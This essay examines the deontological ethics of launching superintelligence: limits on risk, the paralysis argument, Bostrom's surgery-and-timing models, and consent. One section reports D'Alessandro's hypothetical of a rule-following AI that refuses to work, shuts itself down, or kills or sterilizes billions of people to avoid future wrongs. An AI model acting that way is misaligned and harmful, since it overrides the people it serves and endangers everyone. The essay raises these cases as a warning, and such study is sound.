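In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in order to continue AI development, and gave his own as 2%. According to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he reasoned that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them.

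Häggström does not specify what risk he would accept, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. He also calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is reluctant to rely on that figure because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

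Häggström mainly warns that the risks accumulate. If a 2% risk were acceptable for GPT-5, then unreleased, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from OpenAI's competitors too. Häggström notes that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks were independent, the chance of survival would fall below half with the 35th release. This is an argument against applying the number to each release, but not against Aaronson's own figure, which covered continued AI development as a whole.

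Any limit on the risk of a single act can be evaded if the act can be divided into less risky stages. Suppose the limit is 10% and a company wants to launch a system with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it can divide the launch into two stages with a risk of about 8% each, both stages are within the limit although the whole launch is not. Huemer finds this paradoxical because it should be permissible to do two things if each is permissible whether or not you do the other.

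One response is to apply the limit to a whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. A legal system that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish some innocent people, even if each jury is extremely careful, so a limit on the total risk would forbid the system. If the limit instead covers only the risks that each person has taken, two juries might need different levels of proof because one had already convicted someone on weaker evidence. AI companies would have the same problem. If they had to share a 2% limit, one reckless company could use it up, and a careful competitor could then release nothing. If each company had its own 2% limit, engineers could get another 2% by founding a new company.

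Another response is to limit the risk to each individual. Courts could then keep punishing people, because any particular innocent person is unlikely to be convicted. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city. The same limit would also permit a 9% chance of killing everyone on Earth while forbidding an 11% chance of killing one person.

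MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar point about the size of the harm. If you were about to press a button with a small chance, just under the limit, of killing one person, and then learned that it could kill a million, you would have to reconsider. So no single probability can be the limit for every kind of harm.

A limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro considers an AI that must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. A rule that only forbids both gives the AI no reason to choose the thousand deaths over extinction. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith develops a version of decision theory that he says can give some duties absolute priority without the known problems. But D'Alessandro thinks no theory of this kind has yet gained wide acceptance.

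### Giving more weight to doing harm

Huemer's own solution gives the reason against breaking a moral rule a large but finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight *W*, one with probability *p* has weight *p* × *W*. For example, if killing one person counts as much as allowing ten people to die, a 5% chance of killing someone counts as much as allowing half a death. You may then drive to work, and a company can't reduce the total weight against a launch by splitting it into stages.

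The drawback of this solution is that large enough numbers can override any constraint, though many deontologists accept this. D'Alessandro describes moderate deontology, on which it is wrong to kill one person to save one other but may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. He distinguishes it from threshold deontology, on which constraints apply until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough, and consequentialist reasoning applies beyond that point. This threshold is an amount of harm, not a probability.

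The stakes of superintelligence could easily pass such a threshold. If it could prevent every death, a six-day delay would mean about a million more deaths. A threshold deontologist who set the threshold at a million deaths would then have to reason as a consequentialist about any longer delay. The difference between doing and allowing harm would no longer matter, though they might still oppose launching, because a consequentialist also counts the 8.2 billion people a catastrophe would kill. A moderate deontologist could still give extra weight to the deaths a company causes, however many people were involved.

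### An illustration of how long to wait

A simple model shows how much this weight could matter. The numbers are only an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a company will launch a superintelligence after *t* years. A fraction *m* of the population dies in each year of waiting. The launch will either end all deaths or kill everyone. The risk of catastrophe is *p*₀ today and falls to *p*₀·e^(−λt) after *t* years, where λ measures how quickly safety improves. Each death that the company does counts *k* times as heavily as a death that it allows. If the company merely allows the deaths during the delay, the weighted number of deaths per person is:

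*m*·*t* + *k*·*p*₀·e^(−λt)

Another year of waiting adds *m* to the first term and reduces the second by a smaller amount each year. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting slightly longer has fallen to equal the cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*t* = ln(*k*λ*p*₀/*m*)/λ

If this number is negative, the company should launch at once.

Let *m* be 0.0076, or about 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. Let *p*₀ and λ both be 0.2, so that the risk starts at 20% and falls by about 18% a year. The best wait is about 8.3 years if all deaths count equally (*k* = 1), and about 19.8 years if *k* = 10. The table also shows the best wait if deaths during the delay count three times as much as allowed deaths, as they might if the delay enables them.

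| Weight of a delay death | Weight of a catastrophe death | Best wait | Risk left at launch | Deaths during the wait | Expected deaths from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3 years | 3.8% | 520 million | 310 million |
| 3 | 10 | 14.3 years | 1.1% | 890 million | 93 million |
| 1 | 10 | 19.8 years | 0.4% | 1.24 billion | 31 million |

Raising *k* from 1 to 10 makes the wait 11.5 years longer. About 720 million more people die during the delay, while the expected number of deaths from catastrophe falls by only 280 million. A consequentialist would see this as a net waste of more than 400 million lives. A moderate deontologist would answer that avoiding a smaller number of killings is worth the additional deaths from waiting.

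The model assumes that the population stays constant and that a successful launch ends all deaths immediately. If a superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, each year of delay would allow half as many preventable deaths, and the best waits would be about 3.5 years longer. The model also ignores future generations and, unlike Bostrom's life-expectancy model, counts deaths rather than years of life. Its results depend heavily on λ, because a tenfold weight adds ln(10)/λ years to any positive wait. If the risk fell by only about 5% a year, the weight would add 46 years instead of 11.5.

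The weight makes no difference if the people who delay also do harm, as several accounts imply about a government that blocks a willing lab. Both terms are multiplied by *k*, and the total is smallest at 8.3 years whatever *k* is, because only the ratio between the two weights affects the date. If the government did harm by banning the system while its makers merely allowed it to kill people, the ratio would be reversed. With weights of ten and one, the formula gives a negative number, so the government should not impose a ban, despite a 20% chance that everyone will die. Most people would probably take that result as a reason to reject either the weights or the description of what the makers did.

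An absolute constraint would never permit a launch, because the risk in the model never reaches zero and the best wait grows without limit as *k* increases. Under a fixed limit on risk, such as Aaronson's 2%, the company could launch after 11.5 years, which is also the best wait if *k* is 1.9. But the date under a fixed limit would be the same even if twice as many people were dying each year.

A large weight can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a treatment choice modeled on Russian roulette. Switching to the treatment is safer for a player, with a 6 in 42 chance of being saved and a 5 in 42 chance of dying when they would otherwise have lived. But if a death caused by the treatment counts twice as much as a life saved, the rule is to stay with the more dangerous option, which the post calls counterintuitive.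 Similarly, in the timing model, an average person's combined risk from the delay and the launch is about 15% when *k* = 10, compared with about 10% when *k* = 1.

### The paralysis argument

So far, the only killings at issue have been ones that a company could foresee as a possibility. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that unforeseeable harms create a much bigger problem for the doctrine. They ask you to imagine a sealed box containing magic dice. If you shake the box you get a dollar, but the roll will either save someone's life or kill someone, and you have no idea which is more likely. They think any deontologist would refuse, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing someone. They then argue that everyday life is like rolling the dice:

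1. Almost anything you do may change who is born. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, and a delay of milliseconds can affect which sperm fertilizes an egg.
2. The people who exist because of your trip will affect many others, as will their descendants. Some will cause fatal crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will prevent deaths. You have no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
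3. If you make the trip, you do the resulting harms. If you sit still at home, you merely allow whatever harms occur.
4. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and stronger than the reasons for helping people. The comparison with helping explains why you may not run over one person on your way to rescue five.
5. Your reasons to help people yourself are not stronger than your reasons to let others help them. If you could give a vial of medicine to one patient or leave it for someone who would use it to save five, you should leave it.
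6. The unforeseeable effects of what you do matter more than the foreseeable ones, because they continue for as long as civilization does.

To combine these premises, MacAskill and Mogensen weigh each possible outcome by its probability, much as Huemer does. The possible harms then count more heavily against going out than against staying home. The possible benefits do not make up the difference, and buying groceries is trivial by comparison. It follows that people should do as little as possible for the rest of their lives. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that deontologists must change their view.

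They also try to answer two objections. The first is that you are not responsible for crashes that other people cause decades later. They reply that it seems wrong to sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians, even though the dictator makes the decision and could buy from someone else. The second is that the chain of events is too long and obscure for you to be doing harm. They reply that if you press a button on an incomprehensible machine, knowing that this will somehow kill a person in the front row of the audience, you have plainly killed that person.

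MacAskill and Mogensen are less confident about the third premise, because people can sometimes kill by keeping still, as in Bennett's case of sitting on someone's chest. Bennett's account might even imply that by sitting at home you bring about the particular future that follows, since almost anything else you did would have led to a different one. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that you could bring about a whole future without bringing about each event in it, because any single death might also have happened under most of your alternatives. If sitting still is not the best way to avoid doing harm, they suspect the best way would be almost as unattractive.

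### Launching, waiting and unforeseeable harm

A superintelligence would change when nearly everyone has children, and with whom, so the paralysis argument applies to launching one. It also applies to most ways of waiting. A government that stops a training run sends inspectors and puts engineers out of work. A company that shelves its model still has employees who drive to the office. These activities change who will be born, and some of those people will kill others. Only people who stayed home and did nothing would avoid the argument, and campaigners for a pause don't propose that. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason against both launching a superintelligence and taking steps to stop one.

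MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution does not settle the timing either. They suggest that you may act if your whole life is devoted to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence could claim to be doing this, but so could someone who wants to build it soon because they think it would protect humanity from other dangers.

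Unruh thinks deontologists can escape paralysis without becoming so demanding. She first rejects two simpler replies. One is that the harms are too remote to count. She objects that you know your trip to the supermarket will probably harm someone, even though you can't know whom, and the same is true of pouring a slow-acting poison into a well. The other reply is her own argument for permitting everyday risks. That argument covers only small risks, and a fatal crash somewhere in the future is almost certain.

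Unruh's solution depends on three cases about a highway bridge. In *Doing*, Ann puts a rock on the railing, from which it will probably fall onto the road. In *Allowing*, the rock is already there and Ann fails to remove it. In *Replacing*, she swaps the rock for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done the harm. But swapping the rocks, unlike putting one on an empty railing, did not increase the danger to anyone. Unruh argues that everyday behavior is like swapping the rocks, because your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent any particular person's death 200 years from now as to cause it.

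In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh states the general principle that if an act does not increase anyone's ex ante risk of harm (the risk before the outcome is known), the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it, other things being equal. The reason against killing keeps its usual extra strength when you put someone in greater danger, as when you drive toward a pedestrian, and loses it only when the effects of your act are as likely to protect each person as to harm them.

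This principle removes the unforeseeable effects of both launching and waiting from the argument, but it does not excuse the risk of catastrophe. A healthy young person who faces a 20% chance of being killed by a new AI system is like a driver approaching a bridge on which Ann has just put a rock. A sick person whose government blocks a safe and effective system is also in greater danger than before, so if the block counts as doing harm, the government cannot use Unruh's principle either. More surprisingly, if a launch reduced everyone's overall risk of an early death, the principle would give the reason against doing harm no extra strength, and *k* would fall to 1 in the timing model.

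MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an act can violate the constraint even if it is a good bet for everyone in advance. They borrow a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an onboard AI that will prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian whenever stopping would cause more patients inside to die. Everyone in the town might be safer with this ambulance, since they are all as likely to need it as to be in its way. But MacAskill and Mogensen think the town must not use it, for the same reason that a human driver must not run someone over to save five.

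Someone who accepts Unruh's principle could reply that the ambulance eventually endangers a particular pedestrian in full view, while no one can ever identify the distant victims of a trip to the supermarket. That reply would justify the trip, but it would not help the makers of a superintelligence, because the victims would also be in plain view when the system attacked them.

Richard Chappell suggests a different solution in his blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), crediting the idea to David O'Brien. Deontologists could limit their constraints to harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals. You do not intend the crashes that follow from your trip to the supermarket, and they do not help you buy milk, so you may go. Unintended harms would still count, but only in the way consequentialists count them.

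Limiting the constraint to intended killing would avoid paralysis but weaken the constraint considerably. Chappell expects most deontologists to want a rule against running over one person on the way to rescuing five, and the limited constraint would not forbid this because the driver does not intend to kill anyone. Hardly anyone on either side of the argument over superintelligence intends people to die, so neither side could use the constraint against the other, and they would have to compare the expected deaths directly. Huemer adds that people may be unable to know their own intentions for certain, so even a ban on intended killing has to deal with risk.

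Chappell suspects that our intuitions about doing harm mostly depend on how noticeable the victim is. We care much more about a person we can see or touch than about an unknown person who will die in the distant future. If the constraint against doing harm reflects nothing more than this, he doubts that it is well justified even in ordinary cases. His suspicion is a problem for people who use the constraint to justify delay, because an attack by a machine is easy to picture, whereas nobody can identify the patients who will die because a cure comes a year late. Woollard could answer that her defense of the doctrine rests on people's authority over their own bodies, which they have whether or not anyone notices them.

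### AI systems that follow deontological rules

D'Alessandro applies the paralysis argument to AI systems. Some researchers hope to make AI safe by training it to follow moral rules, and deontological rules look promising because they emphasize avoiding harm. But D'Alessandro warns that a powerful system might draw conclusions from those rules that most people would never act on. If it reasoned that nearly everything it did would cause unforeseeable harm, it might refuse to work or shut itself down.

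An AI system might also try to prevent its own future wrongdoing. Suppose it believes that creating people is wrong because the harms in their lives count for more than the benefits, and it expects humans to use it to settle the galaxy. Some philosophers think you should violate a few people's rights now if this will stop you from violating many more people's rights later. A system that accepted this view might kill or disable about 10 billion people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more. A system that refused to commit any wrong to prevent others would be less dangerous, but D'Alessandro thinks it might still sterilize everyone if it judged this permissible.

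Adding a rule such as "never kill people" would not be a simple fix, because the system would still need a way to handle small risks of killing. If it avoided them all, it could do nothing. If its designers set a limit on acceptable risk, it would have the problems Huemer describes. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's principle is the correct reply to the paralysis argument, so a system that followed it would have no reason to stop working just because its actions had unforeseeable effects. But the principle would not necessarily stop a system that objected to creating people because of the suffering it could foresee in their lives.

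## Does it matter that the people put at risk are those who might be saved?

In the cases that make killing seem much worse than letting die, one person usually loses so that another can gain. For example, Bob pushes a boulder onto Victor so that Bob can reach the hospital. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest also risks a life, but it is the same life the operation might save. A superintelligence might kill or cure the same people, so launching it could be more like surgery than like pushing the boulder.

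### Why surgeons may risk a patient's life

A heart surgeon can usually defend a risky operation by saying that it was the patient's best chance and that the patient agreed to it. Quinn objected that a morality that treats killing and letting die alike makes a person's body a resource for others. An operation for the patient's own good doesn't do this, and if the patient agreed, the surgeon has also respected the patient's say over their body.

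Some operations have only one of these justifications. A healthy person who donates a kidney to a stranger gets no medical benefit, yet most people think the surgeon may operate because the donor has agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses the opposite case, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Even if doctors are sure the transfusion would help, they are legally required to respect the refusal if the patient is capable of deciding. So consent can justify a dangerous operation that has no medical benefit for the patient, and doctors usually need it even when the benefit is clear.

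Emergencies are an exception to the need for consent. Doctors operate on an unconscious crash victim without permission because they cannot ask for it and waiting would be fatal. Someone who launched a superintelligence for everyone's good without asking anyone would need a similar excuse, but most of the world's people could say what they want.

### Bostrom's patient

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can expect to live several more months without an operation. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but could add many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value the later years, and whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available.

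His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

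(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people could expect 42 years instead of 40.

The limit is high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with the degree of caution that Bostrom takes from health economics would refuse it too, but would still gain from a launch with a risk of up to about 93%, because success would give them 35 times their remaining life instead of twice.

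Bostrom's calculation compares outcomes regardless of how they come about, so a year of life lost to cancer counts the same as a year lost because a company's system attacked people. Anyone who gives extra weight to deaths that people cause can accept the arithmetic and still think a launch would be wrong at a much lower risk than the calculation would justify.

### The best time to operate

A patient can also postpone surgery until it is safer. Bostrom's timing model resembles the earlier illustration of how long to wait, but it maximizes life expectancy instead of minimizing deaths. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, *p*₀ is again the starting risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. The best time to launch is after:

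*t* = ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]/*r*

A negative result again means launching immediately. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. This is about three times the share of the world's population that actually dies each year. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
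|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits in the table occur when surgeons improve at a moderate rate. If they hardly ever improve, the patient gains little by waiting for a better one, and if they improve very quickly, the patient does not need to wait long. When the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch superintelligence immediately.

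Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would soon slow as they solved the easiest problems. His models therefore often favor a short pause once the system exists, and sometimes favor reaching that point faster. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, the developers test the system repeatedly and launch early only if it keeps passing, much as a surgeon orders scans before deciding whether to operate.

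The models leave out many practical problems, which is one reason Bostrom draws no policy from them. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a pause might come too early to be useful, move the work to less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom also thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that a treatment developed without superintelligence would soon slow aging by 90%, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

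### A lottery that kills 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader of the paper objected that this makes the simple model equally favorable to the horrifying proposal of killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Before anyone is chosen, each person can expect 42 years of life, the same as with a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader argued that the launch is worse, because the 3% who survive the random killing could have descendants and rebuild.

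The objection also applies at less extreme numbers. In the second row of the table, the best launch date leaves a 32% risk of catastrophe. Each person faces the same risk as in a lottery that kills about a third of humanity.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that taking it would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model. He added that the lottery would give people equal chances but extremely unequal lives, and that some people care about such inequality. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were equally good.

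This last reply depends on a distinction that his models leave out, and it fits some actors better than others. A government that leaves AI companies alone could say that it allows progress to continue, but on most accounts of doing harm, a company whose system attacked people would have killed them.

His point about unequal lives does more to support the surgery comparison. The winners of the lottery live longer because someone else killed the losers. If a launch kills everyone, nobody has gained from anyone else's death, just as nobody gains when a patient dies in surgery. A deontologist could therefore think the lottery is wrong in a way that an all-or-nothing launch is not, even though more people might die in the launch. But this defense requires everyone to have roughly the same reasons for taking the risk.

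### Patients of different ages

Bostrom points out that people do not all have the same reasons to accept the risk. Old and sick people are likely to die soon without superintelligence, while young and healthy people have time to wait until it is safer. People with miserable lives also have less to lose than people with comfortable ones.

Under Bostrom's formula, the best length of time to wait can differ widely between two people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is about four months for someone who can expect to live another ten years, and almost 13 years for someone who can expect another 60. After four months, the risk is still 48%. After 13 years it has fallen to 13%, but the person with the shorter life expectancy has only about a 28% chance of living that long.

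Both people would gain from an immediate launch if the only alternative were never launching. In the simple model, even the younger person would gain as long as the risk was below 96%. But they disagree about when to launch. If a company launches after four months, it exposes the younger person to an extra risk of being killed that is worth taking only for the older person's sake. This is much more like the case of Bob and Victor than like ordinary surgery.

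A better medical comparison might be an operation on conjoined twins. One twin has a failing heart and wants the operation today, while the other is well enough to wait for a better surgeon. They can't be operated on separately, and the operation will either cure both or kill both. It would be misleading to tell the healthier twin that this is simply a risk a patient takes for their own good.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off would favor an earlier launch. The old and sick have less time to wait, and people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations. An opposing view is that life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so only younger people lose much by dying. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a superintelligence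 might remove. He also doubts that family affection changes the balance much, since grandparents care about their grandchildren but young people also care about their parents.

These are good reasons to help old and sick people first. A hospital with one dose of a drug may give it to the patient who needs it most. But that patient's greater need doesn't usually entitle the hospital to endanger someone else to treat the patient. So priority for the worst off would support an early launch only if the younger people had agreed to the extra risk or the constraint against imposing it were fairly weak.

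### People who do not exist yet

People born a century from now would have even less reason than today's children to want an early launch. They could benefit from superintelligence whether it arrived safely in 2030 or in 2050. An earlier launch would give them nothing extra, but it would increase the chance that they never exist.

Bostrom's models cover only what would be good for people who already exist, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this part first. He also points out that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a calculation of how long they will live does not capture everything they want.

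Even limited concern for the future could change the date a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait for existing people is 8.8 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 16%.

It is less clear whether people who never come to exist could complain of being harmed. A surgeon who operates on a childless patient does not wrong the children the patient might have had. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have some moral status as "expected persons", and so have some rights now, though weaker than those of present people. He thinks respecting those rights should still be a key moral priority. Someone who rejects this could regard extinction as terrible because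 of everything that would be lost, without claiming that it would harm people who were never born. On either view, future people do not share in the benefit that is supposed to justify hurrying.

### Can expected benefit stand in for consent?

Some philosophers think you may sometimes act without asking for consent if doing so gives everyone better prospects than any alternative, an idea known as the ex ante Pareto principle. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for each person, even if that conflicts with a constraint against harming people. He reasons that acting in one person's expected interest is fine, and that dealing with a group can consist of many dealings with individuals.

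The blog post *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* explains the main examples. In one, a train is about to hit two of three people, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. All three are inside closed suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train but kill the person inside. That would reduce each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all of them would presumably want you to push.

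Hare supports this answer by breaking the act into steps. A second track runs beside the first and has the same layout, except that its three suitcases contain sand. Each of three buttons moves one person to the same position on the second track and makes sure that the suitcase on that track's footbridge falls and stops the train there. If you press Ann's button, she dies only if she is on the footbridge, so her risk of death falls from two in three to one in three. Nobody else is affected, so it seems you should press it. The same is true of the other two buttons. Yet once you have pressed all three, you have dropped one person off a bridge to save two.

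Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes his example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save all of them but leave each with one paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but it is the better choice for each child individually. Frick would choose it, because the doctors could tell every child, including those who died, that they had acted in that child's interest. He would not choose a vaccine that was certain to fail for a thousand children whom the doctors could already identify.

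Rüger thinks it should not matter so much whether anyone can identify the victims. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot into the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, where thick glass will deflect the bullets but the hostages will be disfigured. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to spare her, since she would lose much more than anyone else.

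Suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage then has an expected level of about 9.62 if the villain shoots into the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque boxes should make that acceptable.

Kacper Kowalczyk found a further problem, which the blog post also describes. Suppose the suitcase on the footbridge takes an hour to push, and after half an hour you will be able to see who is inside. If pushing is permissible only while it improves everyone's prospects, you should start pushing and then stop once you see who is inside, leaving that person traumatized for nothing. A company that empowered a superintelligence in stages could face the same problem. It might begin when the risks were evenly spread, then learn that the system's next project would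 poison one particular region. The people there could hardly be expected to accept, as a justification, that the plan had once been a good bet for them.

Deontologists who won't push avoid that problem, but they refuse to do what all three people would want. *informed consent and the suitcase trolley problem* questions whether that wish would justify the push. It considers a version of the case with one person on a ledge and five on the track, and argues that the consent we can presume from people in suitcases is not informed.

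Even if Hare is right, his principle would not justify an early launch. It applies only when one option is better for everyone than all the others, and no launch date is best for both the older and the younger person. The principle rules out waiting longer than 13 years, since both would prefer an earlier date. But it doesn't settle which date to choose between four months and 13 years, because any change within that range that is better for one of them is worse for the other.

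On Frick's version of contractualism, the right date is the one that minimizes the strongest complaint anyone has in advance. If we measure a person's complaint by the expected years they lose compared with their own best date, the two people's complaints are equal after a wait of about four years and nine months. Each then loses about 90 expected years out of several hundred. This calculation gives equal weight to a year lost to disease and a year lost to an AI attack. If being killed gives a person a stronger complaint than being left to die, the fair date would be later.

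*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine activities that, unlike Frick's vaccination case, cannot be split into identical gambles for each person. One possible way to justify such activities to people who bear more risk than others is to compensate them. A company could pay young people in advance for accepting an earlier launch, but it could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

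### Asking eight billion people

In Häggström's taxi case, the driver who wants to jump the drawbridge to save five minutes at least asks the passengers. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people Häggström thought the release might endanger. Häggström accepts that an AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but many more lives would be at risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. He thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

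The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for taking such a risk without asking the people exposed to it. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They considered this very unlikely, but Häggström notes that a report on the question still called for further work. The public learned of the danger only after the test.

Häggström does not think every person should have a veto, because one refusal could then stop any project that affected many people, and he thinks technological progress would halt. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argued that informed consent is the wrong standard for decisions about whole groups. A patient can refuse an operation, but people who vote against a dam or a factory still have to live beside it if the majority approves it. Hansson would not call majority approval informed consent, because it "leaves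 individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue that voters understand. In a later essay, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

A majority vote would give a launch more legitimacy than a decision by one company, but the launch would still differ from ordinary surgery. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses just because most of the other people on the ward voted for it. Voters who accept a risk for themselves can't waive other people's rights. Democracies do impose some risks on people who vote against them, as when they allow cars on the roads. One justification is that each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override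 it as part of a fair system that benefits everyone. Driving arguably fits, because the risks are small and most people both impose and accept them. With superintelligence, a few companies would impose a risk of extinction on everyone else.

Surveys could partly answer what people would choose. Häggström guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. We should not treat his guess as people's refusal, or Bostrom's figures as their agreement. To measure support for a particular date, a survey would have to mention both the risk of acting and the deaths during a delay, and report the answers by age and health.

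Guesses about what old and sick people want are especially unreliable. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. A young engineer could also misjudge elderly people by assuming that they have had enough of life, or that they would gamble everything to get more of it.

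### Must the dying consent to waiting?

Even if launching superintelligence requires the consent of the people it might kill, delaying it may not require the consent of the people who will die waiting. Consent usually gives someone permission to do what would otherwise violate your rights. A surgeon needs your permission to cut you open, but not to decline an operation that seems too dangerous. If withholding superintelligence merely allows people to die, those who withhold it do not need those people's permission, though they may still owe them a good reason.

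The dying have a stronger complaint if someone else stops a willing surgeon from operating. A patient with a few months to live might reasonably ask why healthy officials should decide how much risk she can take. If the operation endangered only her, her consent would be a powerful reason to allow it. But launching a superintelligence would also endanger her neighbors, and she can't consent for them. They have no authority to accept a longer wait on her behalf, but they don't need any authority over her to refuse a risk to themselves.

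Her interests still matter. Bostrom warns that the people who control the launch may, at any given time, be neither very old nor very sick. They could keep choosing to wait, and by the time they fell ill, a younger group might have taken over with its own reasons for delay. Giving every adult an equal vote might not solve this, since people with a few months to live are a small minority. Giving patients a formal role in deciding when a pause should end would make it harder for healthy people to postpone the launch indefinitely when they lose nothing by waiting.

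Patients could also decide individually whether to accept the risks of pursuing some of the benefits. If researchers used a contained AI system to design a cancer drug, a dying patient could volunteer for an early trial without exposing anyone else to the same danger. This would be like ordinary surgery, in which one patient accepts a risk for the chance of a cure. The comparison fails only when the treatment requires giving the system enough power to endanger people who have not agreed to the risk.

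## Can a government or regulator claim only to allow harm?

A dying patient who wants to join an early drug trial needs both a willing drug company and a regulator's permission. If the regulator refuses and the patient dies, officials may say that they merely failed to prevent her death. A government that delayed superintelligence could say the same about everyone who died during the delay. Philosophers disagree about whether stopping a willing rescuer, such as the drug company, counts as doing harm. Some legal scholars think the answer hardly matters here, because governments cannot use the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

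### Governments always have some policy

The best-known version of this argument comes from a debate about the death penalty. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, started from a study suggesting that each execution in the United States prevented about 18 murders. If so, they argued, states that refused to execute murderers were condemning many innocent people to death. They did not vouch for the study, and other scholars soon criticized research of this kind. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that such research could not show whether executions affect the murder rate. The moral argument is still worth considering because it would apply to any policy that results in some deaths and prevents others.

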